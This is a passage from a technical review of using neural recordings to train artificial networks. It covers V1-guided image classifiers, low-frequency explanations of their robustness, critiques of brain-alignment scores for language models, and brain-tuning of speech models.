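Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019), in *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, asked whether the recordings need to come from a brain. They used public recordings of 392 V1 neurons from three anaesthetised macaques shown 270 natural photographs. A small network called CORNet-Z learned to classify CIFAR-100, the 100-category version of CIFAR, and for the first 10 of its 100 passes through the data it also had to match the monkeys' similarity matrix. This raised accuracy on ordinary test pictures modestly but consistently across ten random starts.

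The researchers then replaced the matrix with three artificial ones. For the first, they shuffled each neuron's responses across the photographs. For the second, they gave each photograph 39 random numbers, one for each neuron recorded in an average session, with the same mean and standard deviation as the real responses. For the third, they used random numbers with a mean ten times that of the real responses.

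Accuracy was only slightly higher with the real recordings than with the shuffled ones. Matched noise gave somewhat lower accuracy than the real recordings, but still higher than no penalty. The share of mistakes that were in the right broad group, such as taking a mouse for a squirrel, followed a similar pattern. It was 22.8% without a penalty, 23.9% with real recordings, 23.9% with shuffled ones, 23.7% with matched noise and 22.6% with unmatched noise.

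A short calculation suggests why the mean matters. For two long lists of independent random numbers with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The matched noise had $\mu=0.495$ and $\sigma=0.582$, which gives 0.42. The unmatched noise had $\mu=5$, which gives 0.99. So the matched noise pushes the network to keep its representations of different pictures moderately far apart, while the unmatched noise pushes it to represent all pictures almost identically. Federer and colleagues did find more varied activity in the layer they had trained on V1. A researcher could train a network for more varied activity directly, without using monkey recordings.

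This result is evidence against using raw recordings from a few dozen neurons to improve ordinary accuracy. It is less relevant to Li and colleagues' experiment, which used denoised recordings from thousands of neurons and tested robustness. Federer and colleagues also tried recordings from V4 and inferior temporal cortex, and accuracy fell below that of the ordinary network. Shao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but they used a different measure, and Federer and colleagues warn that they themselves may not have found the right settings.

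Shuffled data helped in both experiments with a similarity penalty but had no effect in the two with an extra head. The methods themselves could explain the difference. A shuffled similarity matrix still specifies how far apart the network should place pictures on average. An extra head trained on shuffled responses can do little better than predict each neuron's average response, and it can do that whatever the network's features are. It therefore puts almost no constraint on the network, so shuffling here removes the regularisation along with the information from the brain.

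A better control for an extra head would be a target that the network can predict from the picture but doesn't come from a brain. Shao and colleagues came close to this by guiding one network with a predictive model that had random, untrained weights. The resulting network was about as fragile as the unguided one. This is probably the best evidence among these experiments that the content of the recordings matters, although an untrained model's outputs may vary little between pictures, which would make them a weak target.

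### Low spatial frequencies

Spatial frequency is the number of cycles of light and dark across an image, so finer patterns have higher frequencies. Low frequencies carry the overall layout and rough shapes, while high frequencies carry texture and fine edges. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) re-examined the mouse-trained and monkey-trained networks in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* and argued that much of the networks' robustness came from a preference for low frequencies.

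They tested this with hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. As the cutoff between them rises, the hybrid includes more of the first photograph, and at some point the network switches to that photograph's label. The ordinary ResNet18 switched when the cutoff was at 53% of the highest frequency the image could contain, and the mouse-trained network at 37%. The mouse-trained network also improved most on grainy noise, which is mainly high-frequency. The linear model of Lewis and colleagues would predict this if training with the recordings made the network ignore fine detail.

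The network learned, in part, the mouse's poor eyesight. A typical neuron in mouse V1 responds best to 0.04 cycles per degree. The photographs were 67.5 degrees high, so this equals $0.04\times67.5=2.7$ cycles per picture. For the macaques, the same calculation gives $2.43\times6.7\approx16$ cycles per picture. These numbers depend on how large the pictures looked to the animal. If the mice had seen them at half the size, the preferred frequency would have been about 1.4 cycles per picture, and the network might have learned a different preference from the same neurons.

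Blurring can induce the same preference without any recordings. Li and colleagues (2023) put a fixed blur of 1.5 pixels in front of a ResNet18 and trained it on colour CIFAR-10. It was about as robust as networks designed for robustness, although too much blur made corrupted pictures harder to recognise. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) replaced the recordings with pixel-by-pixel comparisons of photographs, and the resulting similarities had a correlation of 0.83 with those derived from mouse V1. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that removing high frequencies also makes networks' behaviour more like people's.

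These results could be read as refuting the case for recordings, which requires them to supply something that simpler sources don't, because a blur filter is easy to apply. They could also be read as explaining how the recordings worked. Any real benefit must have a mechanism, and finding it doesn't show that the brain data was irrelevant. The mouse recordings contained a useful preference, and training transferred it to the network.

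For mouse V1, both readings seem largely right. The low-frequency preference explains much of the benefit, and it also removes most of the reason to record from more mice for this purpose. Li and colleagues had hoped in 2019 that understanding the principle might make large-scale recordings unnecessary. But the 2023 paper doesn't show that blurring reproduces the whole mouse effect. It left the mouse-trained network out of its comparison of robust models because that network learned from greyscale pictures and the blurred one from colour.

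The low-frequency explanation is weaker for monkeys. The monkey-trained network switched labels at 38% of the highest frequency and its ordinary counterpart at 43%, a much smaller difference than with the mouse. Li and colleagues (2023) suspect that monkey V1 also encodes robust features unrelated to low frequencies. Safarani and colleagues had found some evidence for this. They reconstructed noisy pictures from the network's features while limiting the total contrast, so that the reconstruction showed only what the network was most sensitive to. They then adjusted the original noisy picture to have the same mix of frequencies as the reconstruction. The reconstruction had less noise and clearer edges than the adjusted picture, so frequency filtering alone could not have produced it. However, the lack of improvement on snow and fog does fit the low-frequency explanation, because those corruptions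 are mostly low-frequency.

The most direct test used the human recordings. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that networks guided by later brain regions relied more on low frequencies (below 3.5 cycles per image) and on a middle band (28 to 56 cycles) that people need to recognise objects. Across the guided and control networks, robustness correlated strongly with reliance on both the middle band (0.98) and low frequencies (0.87).

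The researchers then tried to produce the robustness by changing the frequency preferences directly. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled everything outside a chosen band, so only that band was useful for recognition. Networks pushed towards the middle band became less robust, despite the near-perfect correlation. Networks pushed towards low frequencies became only slightly more robust, even though their preferences had shifted much further than those of the brain-guided networks. Pushing towards both bands together also reduced robustness. In all of these networks, the similarities between pictures matched those in the brain much less closely than they did in the brain-guided networks.

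So for the later human regions, a preference for low frequencies seems to be mostly a side effect of what the network learned. Shao and colleagues (2026) think the cause is geometric: the guided networks group pictures of the same category more tightly and separate the categories more cleanly. They also report that training on only the coarse geometry of the human responses qualitatively reproduces the robustness benefit. If a few broad facts about how people group pictures are enough, ordinary similarity ratings might supply them more cheaply than a scanner. Comparing guidance from fMRI with guidance from such ratings would help to settle this.

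### Comparison with adversarial training

The standard defence against attacks is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked pictures with their correct labels. Li and colleagues compared their mouse-trained network with the best adversarially trained network of 2019. The smallest successful attack had a size of 0.0034 for the mouse-trained network and 0.029, more than eight times as large, for the adversarially trained one. They pointed out that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training, whereas the mouse data helped against several kinds. They also suggested combining the two methods.

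Later experiments haven't closed this gap. Shao and colleagues (2026) compared guided networks with unguided, shuffled, randomly guided and frequency-biased ones, but not with adversarially trained ones. These comparisons suit their question of why guidance works, but don't show that a developer who needs a robust network should use brain data.

How large the gains look also depends on the size of the attack. In the 2023 tests, the average perturbation needed to make the network give a chosen wrong answer more than doubled with the mouse data, from 1.34/255 to 3.09/255, and rose from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255 with the monkey data. But the usual test on CIFAR-10 allows 8/255, about three standard deviations above the mouse-trained network's average, so almost every picture would still be vulnerable. A network can need a larger perturbation than before and still fail every test at a fixed, larger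 size. This may also explain why *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that a network relying on low frequencies had no resistance to attack, while Li and colleagues (2023) found that blurring helped.

Copying recorded neurons may also add only limited robustness. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) searched for small changes to pictures that altered the activity of individual sites in macaque inferior temporal cortex. If those sites are no harder to disturb than the units of an adversarially trained network, copying them one by one is unlikely to produce a model more robust than that network. People's greater robustness would have to come from somewhere else, such as the combined activity of many neurons or later processing.

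A more robust network does not necessarily have higher brain alignment. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* did find that the units of robust networks prefer spatial frequencies closer to those of macaque V1. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with macaque V4 and inferior temporal cortex, which are further along the ventral stream, and found them no more similar to the brain than ordinary networks, even though they had become less similar to ordinary networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes the related point that robust networks do not necessarily sort pictures into categories as humans do. Researchers therefore have to measure robustness, brain alignment and accuracy separately.

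### Brain alignment in larger models

Most of the robustness experiments used small networks trained from scratch. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, examined more than 600 pretrained vision models, including recent large ones, on eight datasets of macaque electrode recordings and human fMRI, EEG and MEG. They asked what raises brain alignment, and fitted curves of the form

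$$S=E-A\,(X+10^{\lambda})^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $S$ is brain alignment, measured as a correlation and adjusted for the noise ceiling, and $X$ is the number of training pictures, the number of parameters or the amount of computation. $E$ is the level at which the curve flattens. Once $X$ is large, each doubling multiplies the remaining gap to $E$ by $2^{-\alpha}$, so the gains keep shrinking. Alignment levelled off in all the datasets. Different designs also converged as they grew, which suggests that more ordinary training on photographs won't raise brain alignment much.

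Gokce and colleagues then tested whether neural recordings could. They fitted a linear regression from a model's features to the recordings, froze the regression, and adjusted the model to reduce the regression's prediction error. They alternated batches of recordings with batches of ImageNet classification, so the model had to keep doing its original task.

For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, average brain alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535 and classification accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The four other models tested showed the same trade-off. ViT-L, a large vision transformer, had the largest gain in brain alignment, from 0.539 to 0.547. Accuracy fell with all six datasets used for this training. The project's lay summary, in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, calls the effect of neural training on brain alignment "a small consistent boost".

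The gain is small but seems real. Training on one dataset usually improved predictions of the others, by up to 0.01 or 0.02, even when they came from a different kind of instrument. Training on fMRI from the Natural Scenes Dataset helped with one EEG dataset more than with another fMRI dataset. A permuted control suggested that the match between pictures and recordings mattered. Later visual regions brought larger gains than early ones, as in the robustness experiments of Shao and colleagues, and the gains kept growing with the number of recordings. The only dataset that lowered brain alignment was a noisy EEG one, and the drop was slight.

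Using more recordings to fit the regression that measures brain alignment gave a larger improvement, but this doesn't change the vision model. Even switching to a regression that shares parameters between people raised the average score from 0.516 to 0.527 with the model frozen, nearly twice the gain that ViT-S got from training on the recordings.

Joint training is useful to a neuroscientist who wants a better model of visual cortex, and more recordings should make it more so. It also lowered classification accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, which is a drawback for a developer who wants a better classifier. ImageNet has more than a million labelled photographs, so there was little shortage of labels for the recordings to make up for. Whether the adjusted models are more robust has to be tested separately, because neither brain alignment nor accuracy measures robustness.

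## What brain alignment measures, and when it reflects meaning

Researchers often use brain alignment to judge whether speech and text models represent meaning. If a model's features predict activity in a brain region that processes meaning, they infer that the features carry meaning too. Whether this inference is sound depends on how they calculate alignment and on what else could raise it.

### From features to a score

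The score starts from an encoding model, which predicts the response of each voxel $v$ from the model's features $h(t)$ by ridge regression. The researcher fits it to one part of the recordings and calculates $\rho_v$, the correlation between predicted and measured responses, on the held-out part. For a region with a set $V$ of voxels, Moussa and colleagues define brain alignment as

$$B=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\frac{\rho_v}{NC_v},$$

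where $NC_v$ is the voxel's noise ceiling. A voxel with a correlation of 0.2 and a ceiling of 0.5 contributes 0.4.

Papers estimate the ceiling in different ways. Moussa and colleagues estimate it from repeated hearings by the same listener and drop voxels below 0.4. Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, estimate it from how well other people's recordings predict a given person's, and keep every voxel above 0.05. Dividing by a small ceiling magnifies chance results. A correlation of 0.03 contributes 0.5 if the ceiling is 0.06, but only 0.06 if the ceiling is 0.5. This makes it hard to compare values of $B$ from different papers, though comparing two models tested on the same voxels is still fair.

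The regression is also very flexible. Oota and colleagues fit 4,608 weights per voxel (768 features at six delays) to 3,737 brain images. A high score means that some weighted combination of the features follows the voxel's activity. It doesn't show which components of the features are responsible, as *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) points out.

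### A text model that predicts auditory cortex

Oota and colleagues found that text models predict activity very well in the early auditory cortex of people listening to stories. This is the case Toneva describes, in which the number of letters is a proxy for the number of sounds.

A variable can predict a voxel's response well simply because it is correlated with another variable that does. Suppose the response has a correlation of 0.5 with the number of sounds, and the number of sounds has a correlation of 0.9 with the number of letters. If letters are related to the response only through sounds, and all the relationships are linear, the number of letters will predict the response with a correlation of $0.5\times0.9=0.45$, almost as high as the 0.5 for sounds.

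Nearly all of the models' alignment with early auditory cortex disappeared when Oota and colleagues removed simple properties of the text from the models' features. The same happened when Toneva's group disrupted only the information about word length.

Toneva adds that the group caught the mistake only because neuroscientists understand the auditory cortex fairly well. Nobody has a comparable account of the regions that process meaning, so a similar coincidence there could easily go unnoticed.

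### The removal test

Oota and colleagues turned the idea into a general test. Let $L(t)$ be a list of low-level features of the stimulus, such as the sounds in each two-second clip. A ridge regression predicts the model's features from $L(t)$, and the researcher subtracts the prediction:

$$h_{\text{res}}(t)=h(t)-L(t)\,\theta .$$

The remainder, $h_{\text{res}}$, contains nothing that a linear regression on $L$ could predict. The researcher then measures brain alignment twice, with the original features ($B_o$) and with the remainder ($B_r$). The percentage lost is

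$$R=100\cdot\frac{B_o-B_r}{B_o}.$$

If brain alignment is 0.30 before removing low-level features and 0.12 after, then $R=100\times0.18/0.30=60$. Low-level features account for 60% of the original score, and the other 40% needs a different explanation.

This gives "brain-relevant semantics" a testable definition as the brain alignment with late language regions that remains after removing low-level speech features. These regions include the inferior and middle frontal gyri, the angular gyrus and parts of the temporal lobe. Neuroscientists associate them with meaning partly because these regions respond to both speech and text. Under this definition, any feature that isn't removed counts as semantics, even if it has little to do with meaning.

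Oota and colleagues applied the test to fMRI data from six people who had both listened to and read the same 11 stories. They compared three text models (BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5) with two speech language models (Wav2vec2.0 and Whisper). The features they removed included the number of letters and words, the power spectrum, pairs of adjacent phonemes, and the positions of the tongue and lips.

In the late language regions, the text models kept most of their brain alignment, but the speech models' alignment fell to chance, both when people listened and when they read. Removing only the phonological features, which describe properties such as whether a sound is a vowel, lowered Wav2vec2.0's score there by 80% to 100%. Giving the speech models up to 64 seconds of audio instead of two didn't help. They kept considerable alignment with early auditory cortex, so they had learned something about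 sound that the list of features didn't cover.

Oota and colleagues conclude that speech models lack brain-relevant semantics. This finding motivated brain-tuning, which tries to supply what is missing.

### Removing too much or too little

The removal is linear, so nonlinear traces of the removed features may remain in the network. Oota and colleagues argue that these traces don't affect their result, because the regression that measures brain alignment is also linear and can't use them. That seems right as long as the removal worked on the held-out data.

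The opposite error is more worrying: $R$ can overstate how much of a score comes from low-level features. A word's sounds are correlated with its meaning, so subtracting everything predictable from sound also subtracts some meaning. Oota and colleagues' own results suggest this happens. Removing pairs of adjacent phonemes from BERT lowered its brain alignment with late language regions by 20% to 40%. BERT works from text and has no acoustic information, so the removal must have taken out something about the words themselves. The researchers suspect the cause is short words, which one or two phoneme pairs can nearly identify.

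Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, used the same method to study what the speech models themselves contain. They split recorded speech into very short frames, removed the current phoneme from the features of HuBERT and Wav2vec2.0, and trained a simple classifier to identify the word from more than 8,000 candidates. In the best layers, accuracy still reached somewhat more than 90%. Even after they removed sequences of three phonemes, the classifier did far better in those layers than always guessing the most common word.

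They also checked whether the removal had worked. In most layers, a classifier could still identify the phoneme 27% to 29% of the time, compared with about 85% before the removal and 11.6% for always guessing the most common phoneme. In the last convolutional layer of HuBERT, near the input, accuracy instead rose from 46% to 78%. This check is worth running whenever the method is used.

So speech models do hold information about words beyond their local sounds. This doesn't contradict Oota and colleagues, because recognising a word is different from representing its meaning, and Huo and Dunbar don't claim that the models represent meaning. But it does limit what "lack" can mean. Oota and colleagues' main results average over all layers, and word information is strongest in only a few of them. They also tested only six people, so their significance test could have missed a small remaining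 effect. Their results do show that speech models add little to predictions of the late language regions beyond what sound already predicts.

### Neighbouring sentences

Most of the criticism of brain alignment concerns text models, and much of it is aimed at an influential 2021 paper by Schrimpf and colleagues, who compared 43 models on three datasets. The language model GPT2-XL accounted for all the explainable variance in one dataset, and models that predicted the next word better also had higher brain alignment. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain also works by predicting what comes next.

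*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data: ten people reading short passages, five people with implanted electrodes reading single sentences, and five people listening to stories. The original analysis had assigned moments to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage could appear in both. Brain responses a few seconds apart resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A model can therefore do well on a test sentence just by giving it features similar to those of neighbouring sentences in the training set.

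To measure the effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline with no language in it. It assigns each passage its own block of numbers, with similar numbers for moments close together within a passage. With random splits, this baseline predicted the recordings about as well as GPT2-XL or better. It accounted for more than 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the passage data, more than half in the electrode data and nearly all in the story data.

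When the researchers held out whole passages, sentences or stories, the baseline predicted nothing because it has no information about a new passage. GPT2-XL's scores dropped but stayed above zero. In the passage data, the ranking of its layers roughly reversed, with correlations between the two kinds of split ranging from −0.60 to −0.86. The link with next-word prediction also disappeared among models that use context.

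Moussa and colleagues held out an entire story, so this criticism doesn't apply to their brain-tuning results.

### Sentence length and position

Careful splitting doesn't remove every simple explanation. In an earlier paper, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) held out whole passages and added features one kind at a time, from simplest to most complex. The table gives the average share of variance explained in the two passage experiments, without correction for noise.

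| Features used to predict the recordings | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 2.2% |
| Adding a fixed list of numbers for each word | 3.2% |
| Adding the sense of each word in its context | 3.3% |
| Adding sentence structure | 3.5% |
| Adding GPT2-XL | 3.8% |
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.4% |

Length and position alone reach about two thirds of GPT2-XL's score. When the static word embeddings in the second row are added, the simple features nearly match GPT2-XL. These embeddings are fixed lists of numbers, so "bank" gets the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about money.

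Static word embeddings do describe what words mean, so the table is better evidence that brain alignment doesn't reflect an understanding of context than that it reflects no meaning at all. Even the meaning of single words is hard to isolate in these data. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and the number of words accounted for about 55% of what one set of static embeddings explained. Adding the embeddings to those two features significantly improved the prediction in only 7.6% of voxels.

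Even GPT2-XL with random weights, which has learned nothing about language, predicts brain activity better than chance. Hadidi and colleagues showed that position and word count explain over 98% of its score in all three datasets. Some researchers had suggested, based on this above-chance prediction, that the architecture is inherently brain-like. According to Feghhi and colleagues, a random network can count words because an operation in its first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so the sum of the outputs over a sentence grows with the number of words.

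The same confounds might also affect speech models. Oota and colleagues removed the number of words, but neither they nor Moussa and colleagues list position in the story among the features they removed. Hadidi and colleagues cite earlier work that found a position signal in the first 100 seconds of stories. The models in Moussa's experiment receive only 16 seconds of audio at a time, which gives them little information about how much of the story has passed, so this confound probably matters less for them than for a text model with a long context.

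The number of features can also distort comparisons between models. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI papers, 22 of which used encoding models. In one of these papers, when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones that had the same number of features, the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

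*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) draws the most negative conclusion. Jia required each match between a model and a brain to pass four tests: beat controls such as random or time-shifted features, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, depend on the relevant kind of information, and approach the agreement between brain recordings. All 146 final comparisons failed, although the procedure did detect signals that Jia had planted in simulated data. The result is limited because only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the first test had a positive correlation between prediction and recording, and 378 of the 414 came from a single MEG dataset. Since the models predicted almost nothing in this analysis, it can't explain why they predict well in other studies.

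### How researchers who use brain alignment have replied

In *Open reviews* (2025), Nastase, a neuroscientist who works with encoding models, reviewed a 2025 preprint of Hadidi and colleagues' paper. Nastase called the criticism of random splits "unequivocally correct" but warned that readers would apply it too widely. Most published work already held out continuous stretches of data, and the paper's three datasets are small and unusual. Larger experiments, including one with fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95, also found a link between next-word prediction and brain alignment.

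Hadidi and colleagues largely accept this. Their published paper limits its conclusions to the three datasets. They also checked 28 studies that used other data and found that only one had split its data at random. They acknowledge that language models may have a larger advantage over simple features in recordings of people listening to engaging stories for many hours, the kind of data used for brain-tuning.

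Other researchers have looked for brain alignment that remains after controlling for simple explanations. In *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022), Merlin and Toneva compared an ordinary GPT-2 with one fine-tuned on the text that their eight volunteers had read. They subtracted the brain alignment of a scrambled version from that of each model to cancel the contribution of individual words. López-Cardona and colleagues report that some brain alignment in language regions persisted after also controlling for next-word prediction.

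Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, tried to identify the responsible features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's features into a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. People can often tell what an entry stands for by looking at the sentences that activate it most. The researchers used these entries and surprisal, which is higher for words that a language model assigns a lower probability, to predict the fMRI responses of eight people who had heard each of 200 sentences three times.

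On average, 18 entries per voxel predicted the responses about as well as the full set of model features. Surprisal alone was enough to predict responses in voxels that responded mainly to how hard a sentence was to process. The entries significantly improved prediction for voxels that distinguished concrete from abstract sentences. An entry for descriptions of places and scenes was selected for 156 of 160 "abstract" voxels, presumably because abstract sentences contain few such descriptions. Entries for people and emotions also appeared, but so did two that only tracked sentence length.

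This is better evidence of meaning than a single score because it identifies the content and separates it from difficulty. It also suggests that both sides of the dispute are partly right, since meaning and sentence length contribute to the same predictions.

An average over the whole brain can hide such differences. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) used prompts or fine-tuning to specialise language models in six subjects, such as numbers, space and social life. Across 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, the specialised models tended to predict their matching brain regions better than models specialised in other subjects did, and the difference was significant in 12 combinations. Overall brain alignment hardly changed. Controls, such as training a model to write like a pirate, did not produce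 a comparable match, so the effect seems to depend on the subject matter of the specialisation.

Evidence that models and brains share content doesn't show that they process language in the same way. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found brain alignment in Mandarin, English and French, but neither surprisal nor the complexity of the models' features explained which layers predicted the brain best. This limitation matters less for brain-tuning than for neuroscience, because a developer who wants a model to represent meaning doesn't need it to compute meaning as the brain does.

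### What a rise in brain alignment implies

Suppose brain-tuning changes a speech model's brain alignment with the late language regions. The first row of the table shows the model from the earlier example, and the other three show possible results.

| Model | $B_o$ | $B_r$ | $R$ | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before brain-tuning | 0.30 | 0.12 | 60 | |
| After, case A | 0.36 | 0.12 | 67 | The model predicts better only because of low-level features |
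| After, case B | 0.24 | 0.12 | 50 | The model has lost low-level information |
| After, case C | 0.40 | 0.22 | 45 | The model has gained something beyond the removed features |

In case A, total brain alignment rises without any gain in meaning. In case B, the model gains nothing, even though the fall in $R$ looks like less reliance on sound. A loss of alignment is possible in practice, since *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) reports that later layers predict the primary auditory regions less well after brain-tuning, even as they predict late language regions better. Only case C fits the claim that the model has acquired brain-relevant semantics, and the evidence for it is the rise in $B_r$. Readers can't distinguish the three cases from $B_o$ or $R$ alone. $R$ is also unreliable when $B_o$ is close to zero, because small errors in the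 denominator then have large effects.

Even in case C, the gain might come from the speaker's tone of voice, the pace of the story or the listener's rising attention, all of which can vary with activity in language regions. Researchers can add measurements of tone and pace to the removed features and check whether $B_r$ still rises. If it does, comparing the model with static word embeddings would show whether the gain goes beyond the meanings of individual words. The gain must also exceed that of a permuted control.

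If the rise survives all of this, we can reasonably infer that the model's features now carry more information about meaning, in a form that a linear regression can extract. The model still may not be able to use that information. One way to test this is to remove brain-predictive information from a text model and see which abilities suffer, as *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) does. For a brain-tuned speech model, the direct test is a downstream task that the model can't solve from sound alone. Emotion recognition is a poor choice because tone of voice often reveals the answer.

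## Brain-tuning speech language models

A speech model's brain alignment and task performance can each improve without the other. Moussa and colleagues measured both after brain-tuning. Most later speech experiments measured mainly brain alignment, so they provide little evidence about whether recordings make a model more useful.

### From stories to a tuned model

The recordings come from the story-listening dataset of LeBel and colleagues. For each of the eight volunteers, the 6.4 hours of stories produced 11,543 images.

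Moussa and colleagues first matched each brain image with the sound that preceded it. They slid a 16-second window along the audio in steps of 0.1 seconds, producing about 20 windows per image, which a smoothing filter reduced to one sample. A second filter, covering 10 seconds (five images), allows for the delay in the blood response. Of the voxels that passed their noise-ceiling threshold of 0.4, far more are in the late language regions than in the auditory cortex because those regions are much larger.

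Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT divide sound into pieces of 20 milliseconds, so a 16-second window produces about 800 lists of features. A pooling layer averages the lists, and a linear head $W$ turns the average into a prediction for every voxel:

$$\hat r(t)=W\cdot\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}o_n(t),\qquad \mathcal L=\sum_t\big\|r(t)-\hat r(t)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $o_n(t)$ is the final layer's list of 768 numbers for the $n$-th piece of sound, and $r(t)$ is the brain image. Training reduces $\mathcal L$ by adjusting $W$ and the network's 12 transformer layers, while the convolutional layers that first process the sound stay fixed. With 40,000 voxels, $W$ has about 31 million weights, a third as many as the network. It could easily overfit the roughly 10,000 training images, so the researchers stopped training once the error on two validation stories levelled off or began to rise.

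The number of voxels differs from person to person, so each volunteer's scans trained a separate model. The published scores are averages over these models.

The third family, Whisper, was trained differently, on 680,000 hours of audio paired with text. It has an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the words. Moussa and colleagues tuned only the encoder, which kept all three models at about 90 million parameters. They also expected the encoder to hold less information about meaning than the decoder, leaving more for brain-tuning to add.

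### The comparison models

An improvement after brain-tuning could come from the extra audio or from fine-tuning in general, rather than from the scans. Moussa and colleagues trained four kinds of comparison model to tell these explanations apart.

For the permuted control, they shuffled the scans in whole blocks, which keeps the smooth change from one image to the next.

Another set of models learned to predict the features of Whisper Medium, an 800-million-parameter speech model, instead of the scans. The target combined all of Whisper's decoder layers, which hold much information about spoken language.

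The last two comparisons used only Wav2vec2.0. In one, the researchers continued the model's original pretraining on the story audio for 200 passes, without any scans. In the other, they replaced the scans with features computed for the same stories by a text model, either GPT-2 Medium or the much larger Llama 2. This is the most demanding comparison, because text-model features take almost no effort to produce and describe the same material the volunteers heard.

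### Brain alignment after tuning

On a story held out from training, brain-tuning raised alignment with the late language regions by about 30% relative to the original models in Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT. Whisper's encoder showed no significant gain, and none of the three model families improved in the primary auditory regions. Training on shuffled scans or on Whisper Medium's features lowered alignment with the late language regions below that of the original models.

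On three of the volunteers, the brain-tuned HuBERT came close to the alignment of HuBERT Large, which has 320 million parameters and was not brain-tuned.

The researchers then applied the removal test of Oota and colleagues, which measures how much alignment disappears when low-level features are subtracted. They tested four features, which were the power spectrum, pairs of phonemes, triples of phonemes, and the movements of the speech organs. In the late language regions, the percentage of alignment lost fell significantly in all three model families. For Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, total alignment had risen by 30% and a smaller share of it depended on each feature, so the alignment left after removing any one feature must have grown by more than 30%.

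But the reported percentage is an average over four kinds of feature, each removed on its own. Alignment that remains after removing the power spectrum may still depend on phonemes, so the test doesn't show how much would remain after removing all four together. The four kinds also don't include the speaker's pace or the number of words.

### Six downstream tasks

For speech recognition, Moussa and colleagues tested only Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, fine-tuning the whole of each model again. For the other five tasks, they trained a linear classifier on each layer's features and averaged the scores across layers. They also rated how much each task depends on meaning.

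| Task | What the model must identify | Rated need for meaning | Did brain-tuning help? | Did text-model features help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | The words of a sentence | High | Yes | No |
| Sentence type | Which of three groups a test sentence belongs to | High | Yes | Yes |
| Sequence understanding | Which of 46 actions a spoken command asks for | High | Yes | No |
| Phonemes | Which of 39 phonemes a clip contains | Moderate | Yes | Yes |
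| Word identity | Which of 35 words a clip contains | Moderate | Yes | No |
| Emotion | Which of six emotions an actor expresses | Low | Slightly in one family, slightly worse in two | No |

The paper presents the task scores as bar charts, without numerical values. The largest gains were on phonemes and sentence type. The tuned models did about as well as before on two tests of spectral information, so they had kept their ability to process sound.

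In the permuted control, models trained on shuffled scans generally did worse than the originals, which counts against regularisation as the explanation. Further pretraining on the audio made almost no difference. Models trained on features from Whisper Medium, a larger speech model, did as well as the originals or better, but usually worse than the brain-tuned ones. The recordings therefore contributed something that neither the audio nor Whisper Medium provided.

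Brain-tuning compares less favourably with training on features from a text model. Llama 2's features worked slightly better than the scans on phonemes and sentence type, the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most, so a free text model could have replaced the scanner for those tasks. The scans brought smaller gains on speech recognition, sequence understanding and word identity, where the text features brought none. Those gains are better evidence that recordings add something new.

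According to the appendix, the gains are smaller with a larger pretrained model or fewer scans. The brain-tuned HuBERT came close to HuBERT Large on the tasks. A developer who can run the larger model therefore has little reason to brain-tune the smaller one, although the smaller size could matter on a phone.

Whisper's original encoder performed close to chance on several tasks, as did the version trained on Whisper Medium's features, while the brain-tuned encoder did far better. The near-chance scores are strange because Whisper can transcribe speech, so its encoder must hold information about phonemes and words. The most likely explanation is that the encoder stores this information in a form that its decoder can use but a linear classifier can't. Brain-tuning attaches a linear head to the encoder, which favors features that a linear function can use. It may therefore have made existing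 information easier to extract rather than taught the encoder something new.

Whisper's results also weaken the case that higher alignment with language regions is what improves performance. Whisper was the family with no significant gain in alignment, so it should have improved least if that were true, but it did not.

### Whether the models gained meaning

Moussa and colleagues conclude that brain-tuning improves semantic understanding, partly because it helped most with the same two tasks that text-model features helped with. They reason that text models represent meaning better than speech models do, so tasks that benefit from text-model features must benefit from meaning.

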